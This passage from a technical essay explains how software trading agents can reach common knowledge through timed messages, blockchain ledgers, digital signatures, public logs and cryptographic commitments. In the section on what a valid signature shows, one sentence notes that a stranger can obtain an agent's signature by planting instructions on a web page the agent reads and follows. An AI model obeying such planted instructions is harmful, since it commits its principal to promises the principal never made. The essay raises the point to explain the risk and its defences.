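| Timestamped common knowledge | Everyone knows when its own clock reads T | Delivery within a known limit, and clocks that differ by at most a known amount | All act at T on their own clocks |
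| Eventual common knowledge | Everyone knows at some time | Delivery of every message, however late | All act sooner or later |
| Common p-belief | Everyone believes with probability at least p | Few enough losses, and no long chain of confirmations | All act if the likely gain outweighs the risk of acting alone |

In the price example, as soon as the seller sends its price, it is Δ-common knowledge with a window of two seconds that it has done so. If the agents' clocks differ by at most a tenth of a second, the seller can create timestamped common knowledge by writing, "I am sending this at 12:00:00 on my clock, and it will reach you by 12:00:02.1 on both our clocks." Each agent then knows at 12:00:02.1 on its own clock that the seller sent the message, that the other agent knows this at 12:00:02.1 on its clock, and so on. This would be full common knowledge if the clocks matched exactly.

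Δ-common knowledge of φ guarantees only that φ is true at some moment within Δ of the present. Agents can therefore have Δ-common knowledge that an offer is open when it has just closed. This problem does not arise for what Halpern and Moses call stable facts, which stay true once they are true, such as "the seller made this offer at noon".

### Replacing the clock with events

Gonczarowski and Moses argue that the standard definition of common knowledge should not require a shared instant. They tie each agent's knowledge to an event in its own record. In their sense, the price is common knowledge if the seller knows, when it sends the message, that the buyer will know the price is 40 when it receives the message, that the buyer will then know that the seller knew this when sending, and so on without end. They prove that sending and receiving give common knowledge of the content exactly when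 the two events co-occur, meaning that in every possible history either both happen, perhaps at different times, or neither does. A note carried by a pigeon that takes seven to eight hours meets this condition, provided that pigeons always arrive.

Under this definition, what people say in a video call becomes common knowledge despite the varying delay, and Aumann's result about differing probabilities still holds. The definition also fits a coordinated attack with a reliable messenger. Suppose one general learns around noon that conditions will be good at sundown, the messenger takes one to two hours, and each general needs an hour to prepare. Without accurate clocks, the good conditions do not become common knowledge in the older sense before sundown. But both generals will be ready by then if one starts preparing when sending the message and the other when receiving it. For a family of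 such games in which a failed attack carries an infinite penalty, Gonczarowski and Moses prove that the best equilibrium is for each general to attack as soon as their part of the new common knowledge holds.

Under the new definition, the players in the mail game still lack common knowledge, because the network may lose a message and so sending and receiving do not co-occur. Gonczarowski and Moses don't consider this a defect, because the players do fail to coordinate, and a definition that credited them with common knowledge would be misleading. They mention a related notion, Friedenberg and Halpern's action-stamped common belief, which does hold in the mail game's setting.

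A defender of the older definition can answer that Halpern and Moses had already explained how people and computers manage without full common knowledge. Few joint actions have to be exactly simultaneous, and weaker forms of common knowledge are enough for the rest. Halpern and Moses also introduced internal knowledge consistency, under which agents can safely act as if they had common knowledge, so long as nothing they will ever observe contradicts it. The defender can add that common knowledge under the new definition implies less about what agents know at present, since a price counts as common knowledge when the seller sends it, before the buyer has heard it. Gonczarowski and Moses reply that "as if" reasoning is imprecise, and that results in other models change when timing is slightly uncertain. The two sides do not disagree about which joint actions a given network allows, so the dispute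 seems to be mostly about which state to call common knowledge. The newer notion is enough for an agent that only needs the other to act once the message arrives, but an agent that needs to know what the other knows right now needs the older one.

### What two software agents can have

If the network delivers every message within two seconds and the clocks nearly agree, the buyer and the seller can have Δ-common and timestamped knowledge of every message they send, as well as common knowledge in Gonczarowski and Moses's sense. They can therefore work to deadlines.

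The agents still cannot guarantee that they will act at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses compare this to a database whose sites record a transaction at slightly different times, with a "window of vulnerability" in which their histories disagree. In the data trade, one agent could use such a window to withdraw its deposit after the other has made its own.

If the network can lose any message, the agents cannot have even eventual common knowledge of what a message said, unless they would have it even if no messages were delivered. Halpern and Moses consider two generals who will not attack if they hear nothing. They prove that no protocol can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will too, unless neither ever attacks. By the same argument, if neither agent will lodge a deposit without hearing from the other, no exchange of messages can guarantee that both deposits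 go in or neither does. Resending the messages can make it very unlikely that only one deposit goes in, which may be good enough if the deposits are small.

The difficulty would disappear if the agents shared a single memory. Halpern and Moses point out that when processors base their knowledge only on the contents of a common memory, anything one of them knows is common knowledge. The computers that maintain a ledger each keep their own copy and learn of new entries through messages, so the ledger only resembles a common memory.

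## What a blockchain makes commonly known

Although the participants in a blockchain cannot all learn of a new entry at the same instant, they can have a form of Δ-common knowledge about it once enough later entries follow it. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol* (Halpern and Pass, 2017) works out what a blockchain has to guarantee for this to happen.

### How the copies come to agree

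Satoshi Nakamoto published the protocol behind Bitcoin, the first blockchain, in 2008. Pass, Seeman and shelat, in *Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol in Asynchronous Networks*, reduce it to a few steps:

1. Participants broadcast new records, such as payments.
2. Some participants, known as miners, gather records into a block and add the hash of the previous block. They then try one random number after another until the hash of the whole block falls below a set limit.
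3. A miner that succeeds adds the block to its own chain and broadcasts the result.
4. A participant that receives a valid chain longer than its own switches to it.

The guessing in step 2 takes the place of a vote. Anyone can join, so an attacker could win a vote by inventing thousands of participants, but guessing takes computing power, which an attacker can't fake. The hashes also tie each block to the one before, so to change an old record, an attacker has to redo the guessing for that block and every later one.

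Two participants can have different ledgers because step 3 takes time. Suppose two miners find a block almost simultaneously, and the buyer receives one block first while the seller receives the other. The two chains are equally long, so neither agent switches. If the next block extends the buyer's chain, that chain becomes longer, so the seller drops its own last block and switches to the buyer's chain. This is called a reorganisation, and any record that was only in the dropped block has to wait to be included in a later one.

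### Two guarantees about older entries

Since the newest entries can change, Halpern and Pass consider only older ones. Call an entry T deep if at least T entries come after it, and call a participant honest if it has followed the protocol ever since it joined. Halpern and Pass then define two properties:

- T-consistency: if an entry is T deep in one honest participant's ledger, then from that moment on every honest participant's ledger contains it, with the same entries before it.
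- Δ-weak growth: if one honest participant's ledger has N entries, then from Δ later on every honest participant's ledger has at least N.

T-consistency alone does not make a contract common knowledge. Suppose T is 6 and entry 100 is a contract between the buyer and the seller. The seller's ledger has 106 entries, so the contract is six deep there. By T-consistency, the buyer's ledger also contains the contract, but it may have only 103 entries. The contract is then only three deep in the buyer's ledger, and as far as the buyer knows, a reorganisation could still remove it. If the buyer's ledger never grows, the buyer never learns that the contract is settled or that the seller knows it is.

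Δ-weak growth ensures that the buyer's ledger reaches at least 106 entries within Δ. By T-consistency, its first 100 entries match the seller's, so the contract is then six deep for the buyer too. Growth alone would not have been enough either, because it concerns only the ledgers' length, not their contents.

Together, the two properties imply that if an entry is T deep in one honest participant's ledger, it will be T deep in every honest participant's ledger within time Δ and remain so. Halpern and Pass call this T-Δ-acceptability. It is slightly weaker than the two properties combined, since it allows the entry to be missing from the other ledgers for up to Δ.

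### The theorem

Halpern and Pass prove that a protocol is T-Δ-acceptable exactly when every entry that is T deep in an honest participant's ledger is Δ-□-common knowledge among the honest participants. To define this, let Dφ mean that from Δ later on, every participant that is honest at the time knows φ. In symbols, with ○^Δ for "Δ from now" and □ for "from then on":

$$D\varphi \equiv \bigcirc^{\Delta}\Box E\varphi$$

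$$C^{\Delta\Box}\varphi \equiv D\varphi \wedge DD\varphi \wedge DDD\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

The □ extends the knowledge to participants who join later. Ordinary Δ-common knowledge in a changing group would not do so, because it says nothing about what the members know after the window closes. If the contract is six deep in the seller's ledger at noon and Δ is ten minutes, then from 12:10 on every honest participant knows that the contract is six deep, including one that joins next year. (Pass and colleagues count newcomers as honest only once they have downloaded the chain.)

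For the proof, let φ be "the contract is T deep in my ledger", where "my" refers to whichever participant is in question. Suppose φ is true of the seller. By T-Δ-acceptability, φ is true of every honest participant from Δ later on, and since each can read its own ledger, each then knows φ. This is Dφ. Since φ is now true of every honest participant, the same step applies to each of them and gives DDφ, and so on without end. The word "my" is needed because each step of the induction must end with the same fact it started from, and "the contract is T deep in the seller's ledger" and "the contract is T deep in the buyer's ledger" are different facts. Conversely, Dφ implies that φ is true of every honest participant from Δ later on, because nobody can know a falsehood.

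Participants don't have to know that they are honest, which is useful because a fault could make one break the protocol without noticing. Halpern and Pass count a participant as knowing φ for this purpose if it knows that its own honesty implies φ. But each participant needs its own copy of the ledger, and an agent that asks a service what the ledger contains also depends on that service.

Message delays limit common knowledge on a blockchain too. Pass and colleagues show that if there is no limit on delays, even an attacker with a small share of the computing power can break consistency. The attacker holds back the honest miners' messages until its own chain is the longest, and then everyone switches to that chain.

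### The version with probability 1 − ε

No known blockchain protocol is T-Δ-acceptable with certainty. Nakamoto's is acceptable with high probability if honest participants have most of the computing power and the puzzle is hard enough for the network's delays. Halpern and Pass therefore also consider protocols for which, whatever strategy the attacker follows, the whole history of the ledger is T-Δ-acceptable with probability at least 1 − ε. They prove that a protocol meets this condition if and only if some set of good histories has probability at least 1 − ε and an entry that is T deep in an honest participant's ledger is Δ-□-common knowledge on the supposition that the actual history is in that set.

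The supposition is included because a participant may learn that something has gone wrong, such as that one firm now controls most of the mining. The participant then has good reason to doubt the ledger, even though ε has not changed. The result therefore differs from common p-belief with p = 1 − ε, which would require every participant to be that confident at the time.

In *Probabilistic Consensus of the Blockchain Protocol*, Marinković, Glavan and colleagues instead work with the probabilities that participants currently assign, using a logic that combines time, knowledge and probability. They write p_f for the probability that a round of mining produces a fork, meaning two competing blocks. They take it as an axiom that once a participant has accepted a chain reaching *z* rounds past a block, it assigns a probability of at least 1 − p_f^z to everyone having accepted that block. They then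 prove that this probability is common knowledge. If 1 per cent of rounds produced forks, three further rounds would reduce the chance of disagreement to at most one in a million. They also assume that every participant is honest and that messages arrive well within a round, so this figure covers accidental forks but not attacks.

### Honest participants can post lies

"Honest" in these theorems means only that a participant follows the protocol. A seller that posts "I will deliver within an hour" without intending to deliver is honest in this sense if its software handles blocks correctly. Once the post is T deep, it is Δ-□-common knowledge that the post is on the ledger, but not that the seller will deliver.

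Brünnler, Flumini and Studer (2017), in *A Logic of Blockchain Updates*, give a model in which the gap is easy to see. A block in their logic is a number and a statement, and a participant whose chain has *l* blocks treats a new block as follows:

- If its number is *l* or lower, the participant ignores it.
- If its number is *l* + 1, the participant adds it, provided the statement is consistent with the chain and with what the participant already accepted.
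- If its number is higher, the participant stores it until the missing blocks arrive.

The check in the second case is for consistency, not truth. Suppose the seller's dataset is incomplete, but block 1 states that it is complete. A participant with no information to the contrary adds the block and accepts the statement from then on. If block 2 correctly states that the dataset is incomplete, the participant rejects block 2 because it contradicts block 1.

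Unlike the basic logic of public announcements, this logic therefore allows accepted statements to be false. But it cannot express what one participant knows about another's knowledge, and therefore cannot express common knowledge. Its chains also never get shorter, which rules out reorganisations.

### Signing a contract with a ten-minute Δ

Halpern and Pass use a small game to test whether this kind of knowledge is good enough for contracts. Say the buyer and the seller want to sign a supply contract, but only once a regulator has posted a licence for the data on the ledger. The signing happens off the ledger. A judge with its own copy of the ledger decides the outcome, and Δ is ten minutes:

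- If both sign within 20 minutes of the licence first being T deep in the judge's ledger, both get a high payoff. (The period has to be at least 2Δ.)
- If only one signs, that agent gets −∞ and the other gets 0.
- If neither signs, both get 0.
- An agent that signs gets −∞ if the licence does not become T deep in the judge's ledger within the same period.

Each agent's strategy is to sign as soon as the licence is T deep in its own ledger. One possible course of events is this:

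| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The licence is T deep in the seller's ledger, and the seller signs |
| 12:04 | The licence is T deep in the judge's ledger, and the 20 minutes begin |
| 12:10 | The licence is T deep in the buyer's ledger at the latest, and the buyer signs |

Once the licence is T deep in one of the three ledgers, it is T deep in the other two within ten minutes. The two signatures are therefore at most ten minutes apart, and both meet the judge's deadline. Neither agent gains by doing anything else, since refusing to sign gives 0 instead of the high payoff, and signing before the licence is T deep risks −∞. Without Δ-weak growth, the seller could sign at noon and the buyer might never see the licence T deep, leaving the seller as the only signatory.

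Halpern and Pass show that this strategy is an equilibrium, but it is not the only one. If each agent expects the other never to sign, neither signs, because an agent that signs alone gets a payoff of −∞. To sign safely, each agent needs the knowledge and must also expect the other to act on it.

If the agents are to sign on the ledger itself, they also need liveness, which means that a record from an honest participant appears on the ledger within some known time. Consistency and weak growth do not provide it, since a ledger that stayed empty forever would have both. In Nakamoto's protocol, liveness depends on how many blocks the honest miners contribute. Pass and colleagues show that an attacker with a fraction ρ of the computing power can mine up to about ρ/(1 − ρ) of the blocks on the chain. An attacker with 40 per cent of the power could therefore mine up to about two thirds of the blocks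 and leave the seller's signature out of all of them, but the signature would still get into one of the other blocks.

A contract might also set its deadline in blocks, for instance 12 blocks after the licence. Then the ledger must not grow too fast either. If a signature can take an hour to appear and the chain can add 20 blocks in that hour, other people's records could fill all 12 blocks first. Pass and colleagues prove an upper limit on growth for this kind of use. With liveness and this limit, the agents no longer need the judge, because whether both signed in time is a fact about the ledger and becomes Δ-common knowledge like any other entry.

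### How deep is deep enough

Nakamoto calculated the chance that an attacker reverses a payment by secretly mining a rival branch in which it keeps the money. If the attacker has 10 per cent of the computing power and the seller waits until the payment is six blocks deep, the attacker finds an average of 6 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.67, blocks while the honest miners find those six. If it is then *d* blocks behind, the probability that it ever catches up is (0.1/0.9)^d, or one in 9^d. Nakamoto averages this probability over the number of blocks the attacker might have found and gets a 0.00024 chance of reversal, or about 1 in 4,100.

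This is too low, because Nakamoto's average treats the time the honest miners need for six blocks as fixed. In fact they are sometimes slow, and the attacker then has longer to work. The exact formula for *z* blocks, an attacker's share *q* and an honest share *p* = 1 − *q* is:

$$P = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{z-1}\binom{k+z-1}{k}\left(p^{z}q^{k}-q^{z}p^{k}\right)$$

For *q* = 0.1 and *z* = 6 it gives 0.00059, or about 1 in 1,700. Each further block cuts this to roughly a third. The attacker's share matters much more:

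| Attacker's share of computing power | Chance of reversing a payment six blocks deep |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.06 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 15.6 per cent |

These figures are for a single payment. The ε of Halpern and Pass covers the whole history of the ledger, so it has to allow for every attempt an attacker might make. If an attacker with 10 per cent of the power makes 1,000 separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 45 per cent.

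The formula also covers only one strategy. As Pass and colleagues point out, an attacker could instead try to split the honest miners between two branches, or keep blocks back for later use, and it can exploit delays in the network. Their own theorem allows for any strategy. Let α be the probability that the honest miners find a block in one step of time, β the average number of blocks the attacker finds in a step, and Δ now the longest message delay in steps. Consistency then fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially as T increases, provided that the left side here exceeds the right by some fixed margin:

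$$\alpha\,(1-(2\Delta+2)\,\alpha) > \beta$$

The left side reflects how often one honest miner finds a block while no other honest miner finds one for Δ steps before or after. Each time this happens, all honest participants end up with the same chain unless the attacker uses a block of its own to prevent it. An attacker that finds blocks less often than this happens cannot prevent agreement every time. Pass and colleagues find that, with a block every ten minutes, the protocol withstands any attacker with less than 49.57 per cent of the mining power if delays are ten seconds, or less than 47.2 per cent if they are a minute.

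If we take the contract game's payoff of −∞ literally, any chance ε of signing alone, however small, outweighs every possible gain. With finite payoffs, an agent that stands to gain G and risks losing L with probability ε should sign if (1 − ε)G is more than εL. When ε is 0.00059, the agent can accept a potential loss of up to about 1,700 times the gain.

### Records that become final by vote

Other blockchains let a known group of participants, called validators, vote on each block. On Nexus, for example, one validator proposes a block, and then the validators vote on it in two rounds. The block counts as irreversible once more than two thirds of them approve it in the second round. An agent doesn't have to wait for further blocks, so T is in effect zero.

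The two-thirds rule works because any two majorities of that size overlap. With 100 validators, a block needs 67 votes. If two competing blocks both got 67, at least 34 validators would have voted for both, which the protocol forbids. As long as no more than 33 break the rules, the validators cannot finalise two competing blocks. Akash Network's *Consensus Layer* gives the limit as one third of validators for CometBFT, the voting software that Akash and Nexus use. This is lower than the limit of nearly one half in Nakamoto's protocol, but the overlap argument doesn't depend on timing, so late messages can delay a decision without causing two conflicting ones.

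The weak point of voting is liveness. If 34 of the 100 validators go offline, no block can get 67 votes and the chain stops. Entries already final stay common knowledge, but nobody can add new ones. Reactive Network's *How CometBFT Consensus Works and What It Means For Reactive* notes that the method needs a fairly small group of validators, typically 50 to 175. Ethereum, which has over a million, finalises blocks more slowly, so its newest blocks can still change.

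### Reversals of settled records

An agent that acts on the newest block takes the risk these waiting rules are meant to avoid. In late 2026, a reorganisation of Ethereum only one block deep led THORChain, a service for exchanging assets between blockchains, to pay out the same deposit twice, as Maldonado (2026) reported in *THORChain reabre 10 de 13 cadenas tras el bug de reembolso*.

Waiting for more blocks does not always ensure that a transaction is permanent. In August 2025 a blockchain network called Qubic began directing its miners to Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, and advertised the campaign as a "51% takeover". *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) attributes 23.38 per cent of the observed blocks to Qubic, whose share passed 50 per cent in a few single hours but never over a whole day. Competing branches, which were almost always one block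 long before the campaign, became longer and more frequent during it. On September 14, 2025 a reorganisation replaced 18 blocks and invalidated 115 transactions. Monero normally makes recipients wait only ten blocks before they can spend a payment, so a reorganisation of that length could reverse payments that were already spendable.

The campaign also weakens the argument that miners will mine honestly because it pays better. Lee and Kim found that Qubic earned no more than it would have by mining honestly, yet it continued. Its other possible reasons include publicity and the value of its own token.

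Participants can also disagree about what the protocol is. In April 2026, only some Litecoin miners had installed a software fix. Those without it built 13 blocks on top of a transaction that the upgraded miners considered invalid, until the upgraded miners overtook them. index.vn's *litecoin mweb bug allows attacker to create 85034 ltc* reports the developers' view that this was not a rollback, since the discarded blocks had never been valid. An agent with the old software would still have seen a payment 13 blocks deep disappear.

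The best-known dispute over rules began in 2016, when an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ether. In July, most participants switched to new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. The blocks that recorded the theft stayed in place, but the attacker could no longer spend the money on that chain. Some participants kept the old rules, and their chain continues as Ethereum Classic. The two groups share every entry up to the split but disagree about who owns the ether after it. The theorem of Halpern and Pass applies within each group but not across both, because they no longer share a single ledger. A split can also affect ordinary payments. Faridi (2026), in *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal*, describes a minority Bitcoin chain with different limits on data and no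 replay protection, so someone could copy a payment made on one chain to the other.

Validators can also undo records deliberately. Cronos (2025) advertised "instant finality" for its blockchain, where approved validators produce the blocks. On August 30, 2026, an attacker used manipulated collateral to borrow $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lending service on that blockchain. The validators halted the chain and restored it to its state before the attack, in what Cronos Network (2026) called "a validator-consensus emergency action". According to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026), they discarded 10,961 blocks, or 1 hour and 54 minutes of history, including transactions unrelated to the attack.

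Waiting for a handful of blocks would not have protected an agent in this case, since six Cronos blocks take about four seconds. The rollback doesn't contradict the theorem, because validators that discard final blocks have stopped following the original protocol and are no longer honest in the sense of Halpern and Pass, however good their reasons. The validators also couldn't undo anything outside their own ledger, so the $9.19 million that the attacker had already moved to other chains stayed there. Similarly, a seller that had delivered its dataset in return for a payment during those two hours would have lost the payment, and the buyer would still have had the data.

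## Digital signatures and cryptographic commitments

A ledger can make it common knowledge that somebody posted a promise, but a digital signature is needed to tie the promise to the seller's key. The seller's software computes the signature from the message and the secret key, so changing a single character of the message makes the check with the public key fail. Cryptographers call a signature scheme unforgeable if an attacker without the secret key cannot in practice sign a new message, even after choosing many other messages and getting the owner to sign them.

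### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature on "I will deliver the full dataset within an hour of payment" shows that someone or something with access to the seller's secret key signed exactly those words, but not who or what it was. The key may be held by the AI agent, its principal, or a wallet service that signs whatever the agent sends it. A thief who copies the key can also produce valid signatures. A stranger without the key may still get a signature by planting instructions on a web page that the agent reads and follows. The principal can require its own second signature on large promises and can publicly revoke a stolen key, but buyers will keep accepting the key until they see the revocation.

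A digital signature covers only the signed message. If a signed promise doesn't specify a buyer or date, anyone can copy it and present it to another buyer later, and the signature will still be valid. A careful agent therefore includes the recipient, the date and a trade number.

Signing a statement also does not make it true. A signature on "The dataset has a million rows" is valid even if the dataset has only ten. The seller can also sign "You are the only buyer" for two different buyers, and neither can tell from its own copy that the other exists.

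### How a public log exposes contradictory statements

If the two buyers compare copies, they can prove that the seller's key signed both promises, but they may never meet. If every buyer rejects promises that are not in a public log, the seller has to publish both promises where either buyer can find them.

Certificate Transparency applies this idea to websites. A browser recognises a site by its certificate, in which a company called a certification authority signs a statement such as "This public key belongs to example.com". A mistaken or dishonest authority may sign a second certificate that gives an attacker's key for the same name. The attacker can show it to a few victims without the site's owner seeing it. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that come without evidence that they were submitted.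 The owner can then watch the logs for certificates it never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling point out in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the logs do not prevent false certificates. Someone has to notice the certificate and get the authority to revoke it.

Each log hashes its entries, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. It then signs the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, it supplies only the hashes needed to compute the root from that entry, which is about 30 hashes for a billion entries. A similar proof shows that a new root still covers all the old entries, so the log can't delete one without detection. When a check fails, the auditor usually has signed proof that the log misbehaved.

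A log can still show a victim a tree that contains the false certificate and show everyone else a tree that doesn't. Each tree passes every check on its own, and only someone with signed roots from both can expose the log. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, proposed three ways for users to compare what the logs have shown them. However, Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) reports no known case of a browser adopting such a method.

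Educated Guesswork also explains that sites want certificates within seconds, so a log immediately signs a promise to add the certificate, and Chrome requires the log to add it within 24 hours. Browsers accept the promise without checking that the log kept it. In 2023 Chrome asked for promises from two or three logs, depending on how long the certificate was valid, so a secret false certificate needed a dishonest authority and at least two dishonest logs. Chrome also checked a small sample of connections against Google's own records. These checks could reveal a false certificate afterwards but required trust in Google.

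Trading agents can compare signed roots more easily than browsers can, because the agents already exchange messages with each other. The buyer should compare roots with agents other than the seller, since a seller colluding with the log would send a matching root. On a blockchain, the consistency property serves the same purpose by preventing honest participants from having different settled entries.

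### Signatures that convince only one reader

An ordinary signature convinces everyone who sees it, which a seller may not want. If the seller signs a price of 40 for one buyer, the buyer can show the signed price to a rival seller and ask for 38. In 1996 Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo introduced the designated-verifier signature, which avoids this problem. Either the seller's secret key or the buyer's can produce it. The buyer knows that it didn't make the signature, so it concludes that the seller did. The rival can't conclude this, because the buyer could have made the signature to get a better price.

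The seller's offer can therefore become common knowledge between the buyer and the seller while remaining unproven to everyone else, including judges and smart contracts, so the buyer can't use the signature to enforce the offer. The method also requires that the buyer can use its own key freely. The rival would know the offer was real if it knew that the buyer's key was locked in a chip that never makes such signatures.

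### Committing to a hidden value

A cryptographic commitment, the published code that fixes a hidden value, needs two properties:

- Hiding: until the agent reveals the value, the published code gives others no useful information about it.
- Binding: the agent cannot in practice reveal two different values for the same code.

Suppose the seller has a minimum price of 40 and the buyer has a maximum price, and neither wants to name its figure first. The seller picks a long random number *r*, called a salt, and publishes

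$$c = H(r \,\|\, 40)$$

where H is a hash function and ‖ means writing one string after the other. The buyer publishes a code for its maximum in the same way. Once both codes are on the ledger, each agent reveals its salt and its price, and the other recomputes the hash to check them. Neither could have chosen its price after seeing the other's, so the agents get this benefit of a simultaneous exchange even though their messages arrive at different times.

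Without the salt, the buyer could find the price by hashing every whole number up to 100,000, which would take a tenth of a second at a million hashes a second. With a 128-bit salt, each price has 2¹²⁸ possible salts, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

The salt must also have a fixed length. Otherwise the seller could break binding without attacking the hash function. For example, the seller could commit with salt 771 and price 40, which gives the string 77140, and later claim that the salt was 77 and the price 140.

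The code also has to be long. With a 64-bit code, the seller could hash 40 with about four billion different salts, do the same for 60, and probably find a code that fits both prices. At a million hashes a second, this takes under three hours. With a 256-bit code, the seller would need about 2¹²⁸ salts for each price.

A rival seller could also copy *c* from the ledger, post it as its own, wait for the first seller to reveal *r* and 40, and then reveal the same values. Including the committing agent's name in the hash prevents this.

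If the agents have common knowledge that the hash function is secure, each step gives them the following, within the limits that the ledger's delays impose:

| Step | What becomes common knowledge | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The seller posted this code and can reveal at most one value for it | What the value is, and whether the seller can reveal any value at all, since the code may be random digits |
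| Reveal | The seller had fixed the figure 40 before the buyer revealed its own | Whether 40 is really the seller's minimum, and whether it will sell at that price |

In the possible-worlds model, the commit step leaves every price possible for the buyer. Only the reveal step eliminates the others.

Binding fixes the hidden value but doesn't constrain what the seller does later. If the value is the sentence "I will deliver at noon", revealing it proves that the seller had the sentence in advance, but the seller may still fail to deliver. The seller could also post one code for 40 and another for 60, then reveal whichever suits it, so the agents need to agree beforehand which code counts.

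### Flipping a coin by telephone

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) uses a commitment to let two people who distrust each other make a random choice. In its example, Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to flip a coin for the car. Bob multiplies two large primes to get a number *n* and sends it to Alice. Alice picks a number *x*, divides *x*² by *n* and sends Bob the remainder. The remainder has four square roots. Each root has a sign, called its Jacobi symbol, which is quick to calculate and is +1 for two of the roots and −1 for the other two. Bob guesses the sign of Alice's number, she reveals the number, and he wins if he guessed right.

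Suppose *n* = 77 = 7 × 11, and Alice picks 2 and sends Bob its square, 4. Modulo 77, the square roots of 4 are 2 and 75, with sign −1, and 9 and 68, with sign +1 (9² is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77). Bob knows the primes and can work out all four roots, but he cannot tell which one Alice picked. Suppose he guesses −1 and wins. To claim that she picked 9 instead, Alice would first have to find it. Anyone who has both 2 and 9 can factor 77, because their difference, 7, shares a factor with it, so cheating is as hard as factoring *n*.

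Bob might cheat by choosing an *n* for which all four roots have the same sign. To guard against this, he first sends Alice 80 squares. For each one, she picks +1 or −1 at random and asks for a root with that sign. Such an *n* passes this test with probability 1 in 2⁸⁰.

In this scheme the hiding is safe however much computing power Bob has, but the binding depends on Alice not being able to factor *n*. No commitment scheme can make both safe against unlimited computing power, because an exhaustive search will find the value if a code fits only one, and the committing agent can find a second value the same way if it fits several.

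Alice learns the result before Bob does, so if she has lost, she can refuse to reveal her number and pretend she never received his guess. Blum has both sign their messages so that a judge can make them finish. Without a judge, they might start again whenever the exchange breaks off. A player willing to break off once then wins three times in four, and one willing to do so three times wins 15 times in 16. Two agents could agree to count silence as a loss, but an honest agent would then lose whenever the network dropped its message. A smart contract could instead hold a deposit from each agent and keep it if the agent doesn't reveal.

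Blum also set a five-year limit on lawsuits, partly because Alice could fool the judge once she knew the factors of *n*. He assumed that 1,000 of the fastest computers of 1980 could not factor a 160-digit *n* in that time. A German team factored a number of that size in 2003.

### When someone may have broken the scheme

Unforgeability and binding are both claims about what other people cannot compute. Much of the evidence for them is that experts have tried to break the scheme and failed, and AI models have weakened that evidence. HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model working with one researcher, found a much faster attack in 60 hours. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut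 the work needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no system in use relied on HAWK. The model also improved attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, by less than a factor of ten.

Anthropic published working code for the attack on the HAWK signature scheme. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, such an attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The weakness can then become common knowledge, and agents can agree to use another scheme.

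Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that each had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical and "have always existed". The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the new US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. They did not name the algorithms or say how much easier an attack has become, and they are withholding their methods. The US government bodies ONCD, NSA, and CISA had said on December 2 that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The US standards agency, NIST (2026), called for a faster move to the post-quantum standards.

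*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from the National Security Agency's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one behind the widely used signature scheme Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard the same about one such curve from a source he considers reliable. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) is more cautious, because the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving out the others doesn't mean they are insecure. If Valsorda is right about all such curves, Bitcoin and Ethereum are affected too, since they use a 256-bit curve to sign payments. The part of the guidance that Garrett quotes concerns signatures, certificates and key exchange, so it gives no particular reason to doubt salted hash commitments.

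Now suppose the seller may have a secret attack on the commitment scheme it uses with the buyer. The buyer's record looks the same either way, so the buyer doesn't know that the seller's value is fixed. Common knowledge therefore fails at the first level, even if the seller has no attack. If an expert privately assured each agent that the scheme was safe, they would have mutual knowledge of its safety, but not common knowledge.

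The possibility of an attack weakens common p-belief less than it weakens common knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge that the buyer gives a 5 per cent chance to the seller having an attack. If the seller has none, it is then common 0.95-belief that the value is fixed. If the seller does have one, the buyer's beliefs are the same, but the seller knows that the value is not fixed. Under the rule for risky signings on a blockchain, the buyer can still go ahead if its potential loss is less than 19 times its potential gain.

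The buyer should also revise its 5 per cent estimate as evidence comes in. Suppose the two agents settle a series of disputes by coin flips and the seller wins the first five. An honest seller does this one time in 32 and a seller with an attack can do it every time, so the probability that this seller has an attack is now about 63 per cent.

Doubts about a signature scheme also help dishonest signers. A seller that regrets a promise can say somebody forged it, and the buyer can no longer prove otherwise. For new promises, the buyer can insist on two signatures, one under the older scheme and one under a post-quantum standard, so a forger would have to break both. Old promises are harder to protect. A signature that reached a ledger before anyone had the attack is still good evidence, because nobody could have forged it then. But Anthropic and OpenAI have not published exactly when they found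 the weaknesses, and others may have found them earlier, so the buyer can't tell which signatures are old enough to trust.

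## Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware attestation

A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent prove a fact about a value it keeps secret, such as that a dataset has a million rows, whereas others can check a cryptographic commitment only after the agent reveals the hidden value. Hardware attestation is used to check what is running on a machine that a buyer cannot inspect.

### One proof, round by round

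A prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. ZKProof (2018), a standards effort, requires a zero-knowledge proof system to have three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
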